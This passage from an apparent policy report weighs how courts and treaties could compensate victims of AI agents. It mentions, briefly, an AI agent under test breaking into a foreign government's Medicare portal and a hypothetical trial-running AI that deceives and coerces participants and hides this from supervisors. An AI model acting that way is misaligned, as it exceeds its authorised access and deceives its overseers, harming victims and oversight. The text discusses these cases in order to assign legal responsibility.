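One remedy is to divide damages by the chance that the injurer is held liable. If that chance is 30%, the court would award about $333 million for a $100 million harm, and the precaution would again save the developer $7 million in expectation. But victims who win would get more than they lost, while the others would still get nothing. Courts would also need to know how often developers escape liability, which is hard to estimate because undetected cases leave no record. A larger award also makes insolvency more likely. A developer with $100 million could pay for the harm itself but not the multiplied award, so its expected saving from the precaution would fall back to $2.1 million.

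Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, who was hit in the eye and could not show whose shot it was. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his, and held both liable when neither could. If a similar rule for AI doubled victims' success rate to 60%, monitoring would save the developer $4.2 million, so the developer would pay for it. The rule would also give developers a reason to keep logs. However, some would pay for accidents they did not cause, and that extra cost would be the same whether or not they had been careful.

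Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower change to how negligence is proved. When a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, a jury could infer that the developer was negligent without further evidence. The court could go further and require the developer to prove that it took care. Either approach would help a victim who knows whose agent stole their data but cannot easily find out what went wrong in the developer's testing. Neither would help a victim who does not know whose agent it was.

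Under proportional liability, a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Courts normally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so a developer that is 40% likely to have caused a $100 million harm pays nothing and one that is 60% likely pays everything. Under the proportional rule they would pay $40 million and $60 million. Over many cases each company pays for about as much harm as it causes, but only if the courts' probabilities are accurate and fall when a company takes more care. Victims may also recover less than their full losses if some of the companies that may have caused the harm are bankrupt. Britain's highest court adopted a version of the rule in 2006 for workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Parliament reversed it for that disease within months so that victims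 could recover in full from any one responsible employer.

Market-share liability is a cruder form of the same idea. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not identify which of them had made what her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

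One company's DES was interchangeable with another's, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and a model that anyone can download for free has no sales to measure. The rule could also give developers too little incentive to monitor their agents. If the developer in the example had 30% of the market, it would pay 30% of the harm done by every company's agents, including its own. Monitoring would reduce that bill by 30% of $7 million, which is again $2.1 million, so the developer would skip it. The rule's main attraction is that victims would still get paid.

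Joint and several liability applies when several parties contributed to one harm that a court cannot easily divide. The victim can collect the full amount from any of them, who can then try to recover shares from the others. Suppose the developer with $50 million had supplied its agent to a large deployer, and a court held both liable for the $100 million. The deployer would have to cover whatever the developer could not pay, so monitoring would save each of them $3.5 million. The deployer could require monitoring in the contract or pay part of its cost. But a wealthy company may have to pay for harm that was mostly somebody else's fault, and most American states have limited the rule for that reason. The victim also has to show that each defendant is legally responsible for the harm, so the rule is little help when nobody knows who was involved.

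Srinivasan (2026, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*) considers harms caused when agents from several developers work together in a combination that no person approved. Legislators could choose joint and several liability, fault-based shares, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. Srinivasan also wants logs whenever one agent hands work to another, and identity standards that connect each agent to its developer. These logs and standards would probably help victims more than changing the burden of proof, because they address the lack of evidence.

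Liability can also discourage companies from looking for evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates its own risks creates a record that claimants' lawyers can use, and that knowing about a risk exposes it to higher damages. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own logs, and a company that expected a large claim might have searched less thoroughly. Courts can reduce the problem by presuming that a company caused the harm if it kept no logs, but this doesn't help when an intrusion goes unnoticed, because no one knows to ask for the logs.

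### Weil's proposal for near misses

None of these remedies deals with a harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil first proposed making developers pay for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, whenever a harm the developer can pay for could easily have been a catastrophe.

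Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

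According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers and deployers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The clinical trial example does not quite achieve this, because the developer pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong and the participants win. If that happened in one of every ten deployments with the same risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which many developers could not pay.

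American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The punitive damages in the example are 200 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks legislatures or state courts could drop the recklessness requirement.

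Another objection is that a jury cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require cheap monitoring even when it is very unsure about the risk, whereas Weil's award is directly proportional to the estimate. A jury that put the probability at 0.02% in the clinical trial case would award $200 million instead of $2 billion, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

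Developers might also concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Weil accepts that this could happen. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of small accidents is linked to the risk of catastrophe, so that developers gain most from measures that reduce both. He also accepts that the scheme works badly if catastrophes tend to come without smaller accidents first.

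Some critics worry more about innovation. The benefits of a new model go largely to people other than its developer, so Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would make developers hold back models that do more good than harm. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly and still charge developers for the risks. That is sound economics, but it requires a government willing to pay the subsidies.

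The rogue agents of 2026 are close to the kind of warning Weil had in mind. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), published in Just Security in October, calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. If a court thought the test behind the Medicare breach had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive award would be $1 million. If it thought the chance was one in ten thousand, the award would be $100 million.

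A court can assign liability only after someone sues. *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but said his company would not take legal action for now. Large punitive awards would give victims of small harms a much stronger reason to sue, but they would also make developers much more reluctant to look for near misses.

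### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union has gone furthest in writing some of these remedies into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to bring their laws into line. The directive expressly covers software and AI, as *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

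The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several rules help.

- A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so.
- It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
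- If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must presume causation.
- If proof is excessively difficult, particularly because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. It can also generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The defence could matter a good deal for AI, because developers often say that a model's behaviour surprised them.

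The directive would not have covered an incident like the Medicare breach even if the victim had been European. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they do not use professionally, so a government agency could not recover its costs. An internal agent tested on American servers is also not a product on the European market. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have partly filled this gap by helping individuals and businesses bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2026 incidents have revived the debate, including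 about harm during testing, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), which includes an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left.

In the United States, the main liability rules come from state courts and legislatures. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as a key route to redress while federal AI legislation moves slowly. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. That preference is hard to reconcile with the experts' doubt, because a government that relies on lawsuits to keep AI safe needs liability rules that allow victims to win.

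Negligence is the usual basis for a claim, but courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses under it. An agency or company that had only spent staff time on an intrusion might therefore recover nothing. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Hacking statutes are another possible basis, but *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that they assume a human intended the break-in. Porcaro would instead treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, a category that has long carried strict liability for work such as blasting. Ramakrishnan doubts that this will succeed, because the category generally excludes common activities and the use of powerful models is becoming common.

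Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, so the law does not help a victim who cannot identify which agent caused the harm.

Some lawyers think existing law will mostly be adequate. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the common assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary tort law, since human decisions are imperfect too. The case for leaving the matter to national courts is fairly good when the victim knows which company's system did the damage and can sue it at home, but weaker for companies further up the supply chain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, above all for model developers. The gap for developers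 is worrying because they are often best able to make a model safer. A deployer can restrict what an agent does in its own product but usually cannot retrain the underlying model.

### Why national judgments often fail across borders

A victim abroad can sue in the developer's country or in their own, and both options have drawbacks. American courts can hear claims against American companies, but they may decline a case they think belongs elsewhere. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, victims sued Union Carbide, the American parent of the company that ran the plant. A federal judge in New York sent the case to India, where Union Carbide settled in 1989 for $470 million, far less than the $3.3 billion India had claimed.

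A court in the victim's own country will often accept the case because the damage happened there. But the developer may not accept that court's authority, and American courts do not enforce a foreign judgment if they think the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant. A company that sells its products in Australia would have a weak objection to an Australian court's jurisdiction. A company would have a stronger objection if it had no customers in the country and its AI agent got into a server there by itself during a test.

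The choice of law can decide who wins. Under the EU's rules, the law that governs a claim also determines any presumptions and who bears the burden of proof. If one country's law presumes causation and another's does not, victims of the same agent might win 60% of the time in the first country and only 30% in the second.

Even a victim who wins may not be able to collect. If the developer has no assets in the country, the victim has to ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment, and that court may be less willing if the judgment relied on a rule that makes up for missing proof. Nicaragua passed a law to help banana workers who said a pesticide had made them sterile. The law presumed causation for workers who could show exposure and sterility, and in practice employers could not rebut the presumption. A Nicaraguan court awarded about $97 million to 150 people. In 2009 a federal court in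 Florida refused to enforce the judgment against Dole and Dow, partly because it considered the presumption unfair, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. A judgment based on a presumption that defendants can rebut, like the presumptions in the EU directive, should have a better chance of being enforced.

American awards of punitive damages can also be hard to enforce abroad. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensatory part of a California judgment but refused to enforce the punitive part, because it considered punishment a matter for the state. If an American court adopted Weil's proposal, the plaintiff might therefore struggle to collect punitive damages from a developer whose assets were in Germany.

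The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, the main global treaty on enforcing foreign court judgments, would not help much. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. Its rule for tort claims covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only when the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If an AI agent running abroad damaged a victim's files, the claim could fail both requirements. The convention has other grounds for enforcement, such as the defendant's consent to the court, but it also lets states refuse to enforce damages that exceed actual loss.

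Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Such a treaty would need to specify which presumptions and punitive awards each country will accept. Otherwise, countries might enforce only judgments that rest on ordinary proof of causation, which will be the hardest for victims of AI agents to get.

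## How have other treaties compensated victims without settling fault?

Some treaties avoid disputes over fault by deciding in advance who will pay. The usual method is channelling, a rule that makes one named party, such as a plant operator, liable regardless of who was at fault. The treaty normally requires that party to carry insurance and limits how much it can owe. It may also set up a compensation fund, which collects money from an industry or from states and pays victims without a finding of fault. Victims still have to show that the accident caused their loss, so disputes over causation may remain.

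### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear liability law began partly as a way to get reactors built. American companies hesitated to enter the industry in the 1950s because one bad accident could cost more than any of them owned. As Tran recounts, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this by requiring operators to buy private insurance and backing it with federal money. The Paris Convention of 1960, covering mainly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to states worldwide, use a similar structure.

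Under both conventions, the plant's operator pays for damage from a nuclear incident, including one during transport of its material. Victims generally cannot sue the company that supplied a faulty valve. In the Paris system, which includes a supplementary convention signed in Brussels, the operator must have cover of at least €700 million. The country where the plant stands provides the next €500 million, and the member states jointly provide another €300 million. The Vienna Convention gives states more freedom to set the amounts. Above these amounts, victims depend on national law. Germany makes its operators liable without limit, but elsewhere the rest of the loss may go unpaid.

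Neither convention originally covered victims in the other's member states, so a 1988 protocol linked the two. The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, in force since 2015, is also open to countries that belong to neither. The country where the accident happens must guarantee the first SDR 300 million, or about $400 million (SDRs are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). All members then contribute to a second layer, about nine-tenths of it in proportion to their nuclear capacity and the rest according to their UN dues. Half of that layer is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

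The nuclear liability treaties have hardly been tested. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna convention when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. Japan belonged to none of the treaties at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japanese law required TEPCO, the plant's operator, to hold ¥120 billion of cover, about 1% of the more than ¥10 trillion it has since paid victims. TEPCO could pay the rest only because the Japanese government supplied the money. Compulsory insurance is useful for ordinary accidents, but victims of the worst ones also need a state rich enough to pay what the insurance doesn't cover.

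### Oil spills

Victims of oil spills have relied on their treaties much more often. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for pollution and requires the owner to carry insurance. The owner can usually limit its liability according to the ship's size. The limit is SDR 4.51 million for ships of up to 5,000 tons, according to the IOPC Funds, the organisations that run the system. For ships above 140,000 tons, it is SDR 89.77 million, according to the insurer Steamship Mutual.

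If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund raises the total available to SDR 203 million per spill. A Supplementary Fund, which states can choose to join, raises it to SDR 750 million, or about $1 billion (IOPC Funds, 2025). Companies that receive oil by sea finance both funds, and more than 420 of them contribute to the 1992 Fund. Victims and their governments bear any losses above the final limit. Since 1978 the funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid over £770 million, an average of about £5 million per incident.

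The wreck of the *Prestige* shows how the layers work when the loss is much larger than average. The tanker was carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil when it broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002. The 1992 Fund's ceiling was then SDR 135 million, or €171.5 million, and the Supplementary Fund did not yet exist. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at about €1.44 billion. The Fund does not cover about €554 million of this, which was for environmental and moral damage, leaving €885 million. The table divides the €885 million, in millions of euros, under the 2002 limits and under today's limits at the same exchange rate.

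| Who pays | Limits in 2002 | Today's limits |
|---|---|---|
| The shipowner's insurer | 23 | 36 |
| Oil receivers, through the 1992 Fund | 149 | 222 |
| Oil receivers, through the Supplementary Fund | – | 627 |
| Nobody | 713 | 0 |

The system had money for only about a fifth of the eligible loss. Because claims far exceeded the ceiling, the Fund at first paid only 15% of each loss it accepted. But it paid the Spanish government €57.6 million in December 2003, 13 months after the wreck, whereas the Supreme Court did not convict the ship's captain until January 2016.

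The 1992 Fund can also pay when nobody knows which ship was responsible. Tar washed up along Israel's coast in February 2021, and the Fund's member states agreed to treat it as a spill from an unidentified tanker. Claimants have to show that the oil came from a tanker, but not which one. This goes further than any of tort law's rules on missing proof, most of which require claimants to identify at least a group of possible defendants.

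### Falling satellites

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes states pay instead of companies. A state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site is liable for any damage the object does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. Liability depends on fault only when the damage occurs in space. The convention sets no ceiling on liability, requires no insurance and creates no fund, so victims depend on the launching state's willingness to pay. Their own government has to claim for them. If the two governments cannot agree, either can ask for a claims commission, but its award binds them only if both have accepted that in advance.

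The best-known claim concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in full settlement without admitting liability. The convention covers injury and damage to property, but no tribunal has decided whether the cost of clearing debris from nearly empty land counts as either. Australia could face the same uncertainty over the staff time it spent on the Medicare breach.

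A launching state is liable for private launches too, so a treaty can make a state pay for a company's accident without proof that the state controlled the company. But in 1972 governments carried out practically all launches, so the rule added little to what they already expected to pay. The United States would take on much more liability if it accepted the same rule for OpenAI and its competitors.

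### Vaccine injuries under COVAX

COVAX was an international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines, mainly to poorer countries. Manufacturers wanted governments to cover any claims against them, but many recipient governments could not afford to. WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* describes a scheme for 92 countries and territories that paid compensation for permanent impairment or death after a COVAX vaccine. Donors funded it, and Gavi's *The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme* adds that it also had insurance. The scheme had $150 million available, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*.

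The payment is the country's GDP per person, multiplied by 12 and then by a "harm factor" between 0.1 and 1.5. In a country with a GDP of $2,000 per person, an injury with a harm factor of 0.5 brings $12,000. Patients also get $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days. The formula makes awards predictable, but the same injury brings a smaller payment in a poorer country, and no one supplements the award. Applying is voluntary, and WHO hoped the scheme would greatly reduce the need for long and expensive court cases.

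COVAX has compensated very few people. Chu, Chang and Ho, in *Comparative analysis of fourteen COVID-19 vaccine injury compensation systems*, report that by the end of May 2024 it had received 172 claims or inquiries, of which 23 were eligible and 16 led to compensation. South Korea's national scheme, which also covers less serious injuries, received 97,699 applications. Even allowing for that broader coverage, the gap is so large that many injured people in the COVAX countries probably never applied.

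The same comparison shows that compensation still depends heavily on proving causation. Japan approved 74% of the claims it reviewed and the United Kingdom 2.6%, partly because the British scheme pays only for severe disability. But that rule accounted for just 360 of the 6,062 British refusals. The American scheme for vaccines and other emergency medical products is about as strict as the British one. It had found 149 claims eligible out of 8,004 decisions by June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data*. A no-fault fund for AI could also pay very little, despite its promises, if it set a high standard for proving that an AI system caused the harm.

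### The climate fund that excludes liability

States created the UN Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage at the climate conferences of 2022 and 2023 to help developing countries with harm from climate change. Many of those countries had wanted reparations from the states that had emitted most. The United States insisted on ruling out liability, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Compromise Transitional Committee Outcome Falls Short of Expectations and Climate Justice*. The final decision, published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate body, restates that the arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation".

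That wording helped states agree, but contributions are voluntary, and Climate Funds Update (2026) calls the fund's financial future "tenuous at best". By May 2026, 27 contributors had pledged $822 million, of which the fund had received $456 million, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that developing countries had meanwhile asked for $2.8 billion.

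In August 2026, floods in Nepal killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. The fund's board held an emergency meeting in October and set aside $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. This was less than 0.5% of the government's estimate of reconstruction costs, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal before receiving any money. The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) notes that the fund had not yet paid out any money. At the climate conference in November, developing countries wanted the decision to call for faster payments after disasters, but *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the decision referred to this only indirectly.

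The oil funds are more reliable than the climate fund because receivers of oil have a legal duty to contribute, whereas the climate fund's donors give voluntarily. The exclusion of liability does not explain all of this difference, since companies that pay into the oil funds do not admit fault for any spill either. An AI fund could therefore leave out blame without much loss, but it would probably need compulsory contributions.

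### Treaties that never took effect

The nuclear and oil treaties have been unusually successful. Nine states signed a 1993 Council of Europe convention on damage from activities dangerous to the environment, however, and none ratified it. Twenty-four states signed a 2003 protocol on industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes, but only Hungary ratified it. The 1993 convention covered a wide range of industries and set no ceiling on liability, which worried companies and insurers. Governments also had little reason to accept new costs for their own industries when national law already covered most accidents at home.

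A 1996 convention on chemicals and other hazardous cargo at sea copied the oil system and also failed to take effect in its original form. Governments struggled to work out who had received how much, which was harder than with oil because the treaty covered thousands of substances, many of them packed in containers. States rewrote the treaty in 2010 and dropped the levy on packaged goods.

In 2006, the International Law Commission tried to set out what the successful treaties have in common, in non-binding principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities. The principles recommend that states make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to hold insurance or other financial security, and set up industry funds where appropriate. If these measures do not provide enough money, the state where the activity took place should make sure more is available. The principles define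 the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, they cover only harm through "physical consequences".

### Who would pay for AI harm?

Tran compares several of these schemes and expects AI to need some combination of strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and international risk-sharing, but does not propose a particular institution. Others have been more specific. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund for uninsured damage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, wanted governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout argued that governments should insure developers against catastrophes and charge them a fee based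 on the risk.

The first difficulty with any such scheme is choosing which party to channel liability to. A nuclear operator has a licence, a fixed site and plenty of capital. Tran points out that in AI, the company closest to the victim may be a small firm in a poor country. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would be the operator under any definition. In Tran's example of a medical chatbot built on an American model, the operator under the Commission's definition would probably be the local firm, which could neither inspect the model properly nor pay for widespread harm.

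It would make more sense to channel liability to the developer whenever it runs the model itself or sells access to it, because it can then keep logs, change the safeguards and cut off a dangerous user. It cannot do these things once people have downloaded the model, which is a good reason to treat downloadable models differently. But exempting them entirely would reward developers for giving up control.

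Channelling can also be unfair. Germany and Austria objected to it during the drafting of the Paris Convention, and Tran reports the criticism that it lets negligent parties escape liability. The nuclear treaties mostly stop an operator from recovering its costs from a careless supplier unless their contract allows it. The oil convention lets a shipowner who has paid the victims seek repayment from others who were to blame. This seems a better model for AI because deployers and users can also be careless.

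### What would count as an AI harm?

The older schemes cover damage that is fairly easy to recognise. Chemists can often match oil on a beach to a particular cargo, and COVAX had a list of eligible vaccines. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A person who loses a job after an employer uses a biased model, or a country whose public debate slowly gets worse, may have been harmed by AI, but a fund would have no practical way to verify and price millions of such claims.

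A workable fund would probably start by covering a short list of losses, such as physical injury, damage to property or data, and the cost of dealing with an AI agent's unauthorised access to a computer. The last item matters because it accounts for most of the known losses from the Medicare breach. The oil conventions offer a precedent, since they cover reasonable clean-up costs. The fund could also copy their rule on unidentified tankers and pay when the evidence shows that some AI agent broke in, even if nobody can tell whose it was. Investigators would then need a reliable way to tell an AI agent from a human hacker, and a human hacker using AI tools would fall somewhere in between.

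### Setting a levy without loss records

Insurers usually base premiums on past claims. Tran notes that some already sell cover for losses from chatbot errors, but they have hardly any record for pricing the risk that an agent shuts down a foreign hospital network. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest estimates. This might work reasonably well for comparing developers. The size of the fee would be much less certain, because experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe.

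The oil funds mostly avoid the problem by collecting after a spill, so nobody has to predict the next one. Member states decide how much money the funds need, and each receiver pays according to the amount of oil it received. An AI fund could also collect after harm occurs and set contributions by revenue or computing power, although the hazardous cargo treaty shows how much this depends on having something easy to count. Revenue is easier to audit than computing power, but the internal agent that entered the Medicare portal had no customers and earned no revenue.

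The oil levy also falls on companies that receive oil in member states, wherever the oil comes from. The United States never joined the system and runs its own, but the funds work without it. Member countries could likewise charge AI companies based on their sales there, even if the companies' home governments had not joined. Customers would bear some of the cost, and a developer with no sales in any member state would pay nothing. But victims would still have a fund to claim from, which small countries can't count on today.

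### Would a fund make developers careless?

A badly designed fund would weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. The developer in the earlier example can spend $4 million on monitoring to cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 3%, which reduces the expected harm by $7 million. If donors or taxpayers pay for all harm, monitoring saves the developer nothing. If the industry pays and the developer's share of the levy is 40%, monitoring saves it $2.8 million, so it still doesn't monitor. But if the developer has to pay the first $50 million itself and the fund pays the rest, each incident costs it $70 million, including its share of the levy. Monitoring then saves it $4.9 million, so it pays for the monitoring.

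This works only if the developer has $50 million and bears the loss itself. Compulsory insurance provides the money, but it can weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm because the insurer pays. A policy can preserve that incentive by leaving part of the loss with the developer or by charging lower premiums to companies that monitor their agents. For a new technology, though, insurers may not know which precautions deserve a discount.

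The oil industry's record is fairly reassuring. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, while the compensation system was growing. Safety rules such as the double-hull requirement probably contributed much more to this decline than the compensation rules did, but the compensation funds evidently did not prevent it.

Tran is more worried about public money. Governments had an obvious reason to back vaccines during a pandemic, whereas AI companies develop their products mainly for profit, and a state guarantee could leave taxpayers with the losses while shareholders keep the gains. The case for a guarantee is stronger when a government is closely involved in the activity or benefits directly from it. A government that provides a guarantee can charge for it in advance, as Trout suggests, or recover the money from the industry afterwards. It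 can also reserve the right to sue a developer that was at fault. The 1992 Fund can similarly take over the claims of victims it has paid, so that they need not wait for a court to decide who was to blame.

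## Should international action wait until responsibility is clear?

Governments that want to postpone international rules on AI may doubt that AI systems will do serious harm across borders, or they may accept that and be unsure who should answer for it. Debates often confuse these two reasons because a call for more evidence seems to address both. The Medicare breach is a good reason to separate them. It removed most of the doubt that an AI agent can break into a foreign government's computers, but more than five months later nobody had established whether OpenAI had broken a legal duty.

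The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Governments face a similar choice about whether to wait until responsibility is clear, but the reasons for and against waiting differ from those that apply to evidence of harm.

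### What the precautionary principle covers

The best-known answer to doubt about harm is the precautionary principle. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, its leading critic, notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. The wording varies a good deal. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities "should not proceed" while people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects.

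Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is milder. States may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The principle therefore does not cover threats of minor, reversible damage or measures that cost more than they are worth, and states need to apply it only "according to their capabilities".

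Lawyers call wordings like Rio's weak. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts the weak version as sensible because it means only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. Strong versions also shift the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists put that burden on the proponent of an activity. The strictest wording, quoted from Sunstein in a trade-law blog post called *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), would stop the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Sachs defends a more moderate form, in which activities that pose serious threats are regulated by default unless the proponent provides enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

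All these versions deal with doubt about harm. The unproven "cause-and-effect relationships" in the Wingspread Declaration are links between a kind of activity and a kind of damage, such as pesticide use and cancer. The declaration does not help anyone decide which of several companies should act. Strong versions come closest, because they name a party who has to prove safety. American drug law, one of Sachs's examples, makes a company show that a new drug is safe before selling it, whether or not the company would be at fault if the drug did harm. But this works only when someone has to apply for permission. OpenAI was not asking anyone's permission to sell the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and when a product has both a developer and a deployer, legislators still have to choose which of them must prove it safe.

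The Rio Declaration treats responsibility separately from precaution. Under Principle 13, states should develop law on liability and compensation, and under Principle 16, the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution. Principle 15 therefore gives governments a reason not to wait for proof of harm, but they need another reason to impose costs on a party that may turn out to have had nothing to do with the harm.

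### Two developers and one safeguard

Suppose states agree that a risk is real, but nobody yet knows which of two developers controls it. The expected harm is 30. A safeguard costs each developer 10 and works only if the developer that controls the risk adopts it.

| Choice | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bind one developer at random | 10 | 15 | 25 |
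| Bind both now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait, then bind the right one | 10 | Harm that falls meanwhile | 10 plus that harm |

Binding both developers removes the risk but wastes 10 on the wrong one. Binding one at random saves that 10 but leaves an even chance of the whole harm, which is worse overall. Waiting until responsibility is clear also avoids the waste, but it is better than binding both only if the harm in the meantime is below 10. If the harm would fall evenly over three years, responsibility would have to become clear within the first year for waiting to be the better choice.

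Once investigators know which developer controls the risk, that developer could reimburse the other, so that it pays 20 and the other pays nothing. This would make early action fairer, but the total cost would still be 20 because the unnecessary safeguard used up staff time and computing power. But fairness may determine whether the rule works. The Oxford political theorist David Miller argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that states are unlikely to comply with an agreement that nobody can enforce unless they think their share of the costs is fair.

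The example assumes that the safeguard works perfectly when applied at the right developer, that everyone knows its cost, and that a unit of harm matters exactly as much as a unit of cost. It also assumes that waiting is certain to show who is responsible and has no drawback except the harm done in the meantime.

That certainty is the least realistic assumption for AI. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that waiting reveals the right developer, and that otherwise states end up binding both. The expected cost of safeguards after waiting is then 15, so waiting is better only if the harm meanwhile is below 5. If no answer will ever come, waiting cannot be better. This is a serious problem for governments that want to wait until they know who broke a duty, because more time will not reveal a breach if nobody had set a duty. Waiting makes much more sense when somebody is already looking for the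 missing fact, such as whose agent entered a server.

### Duties without a finding of fault

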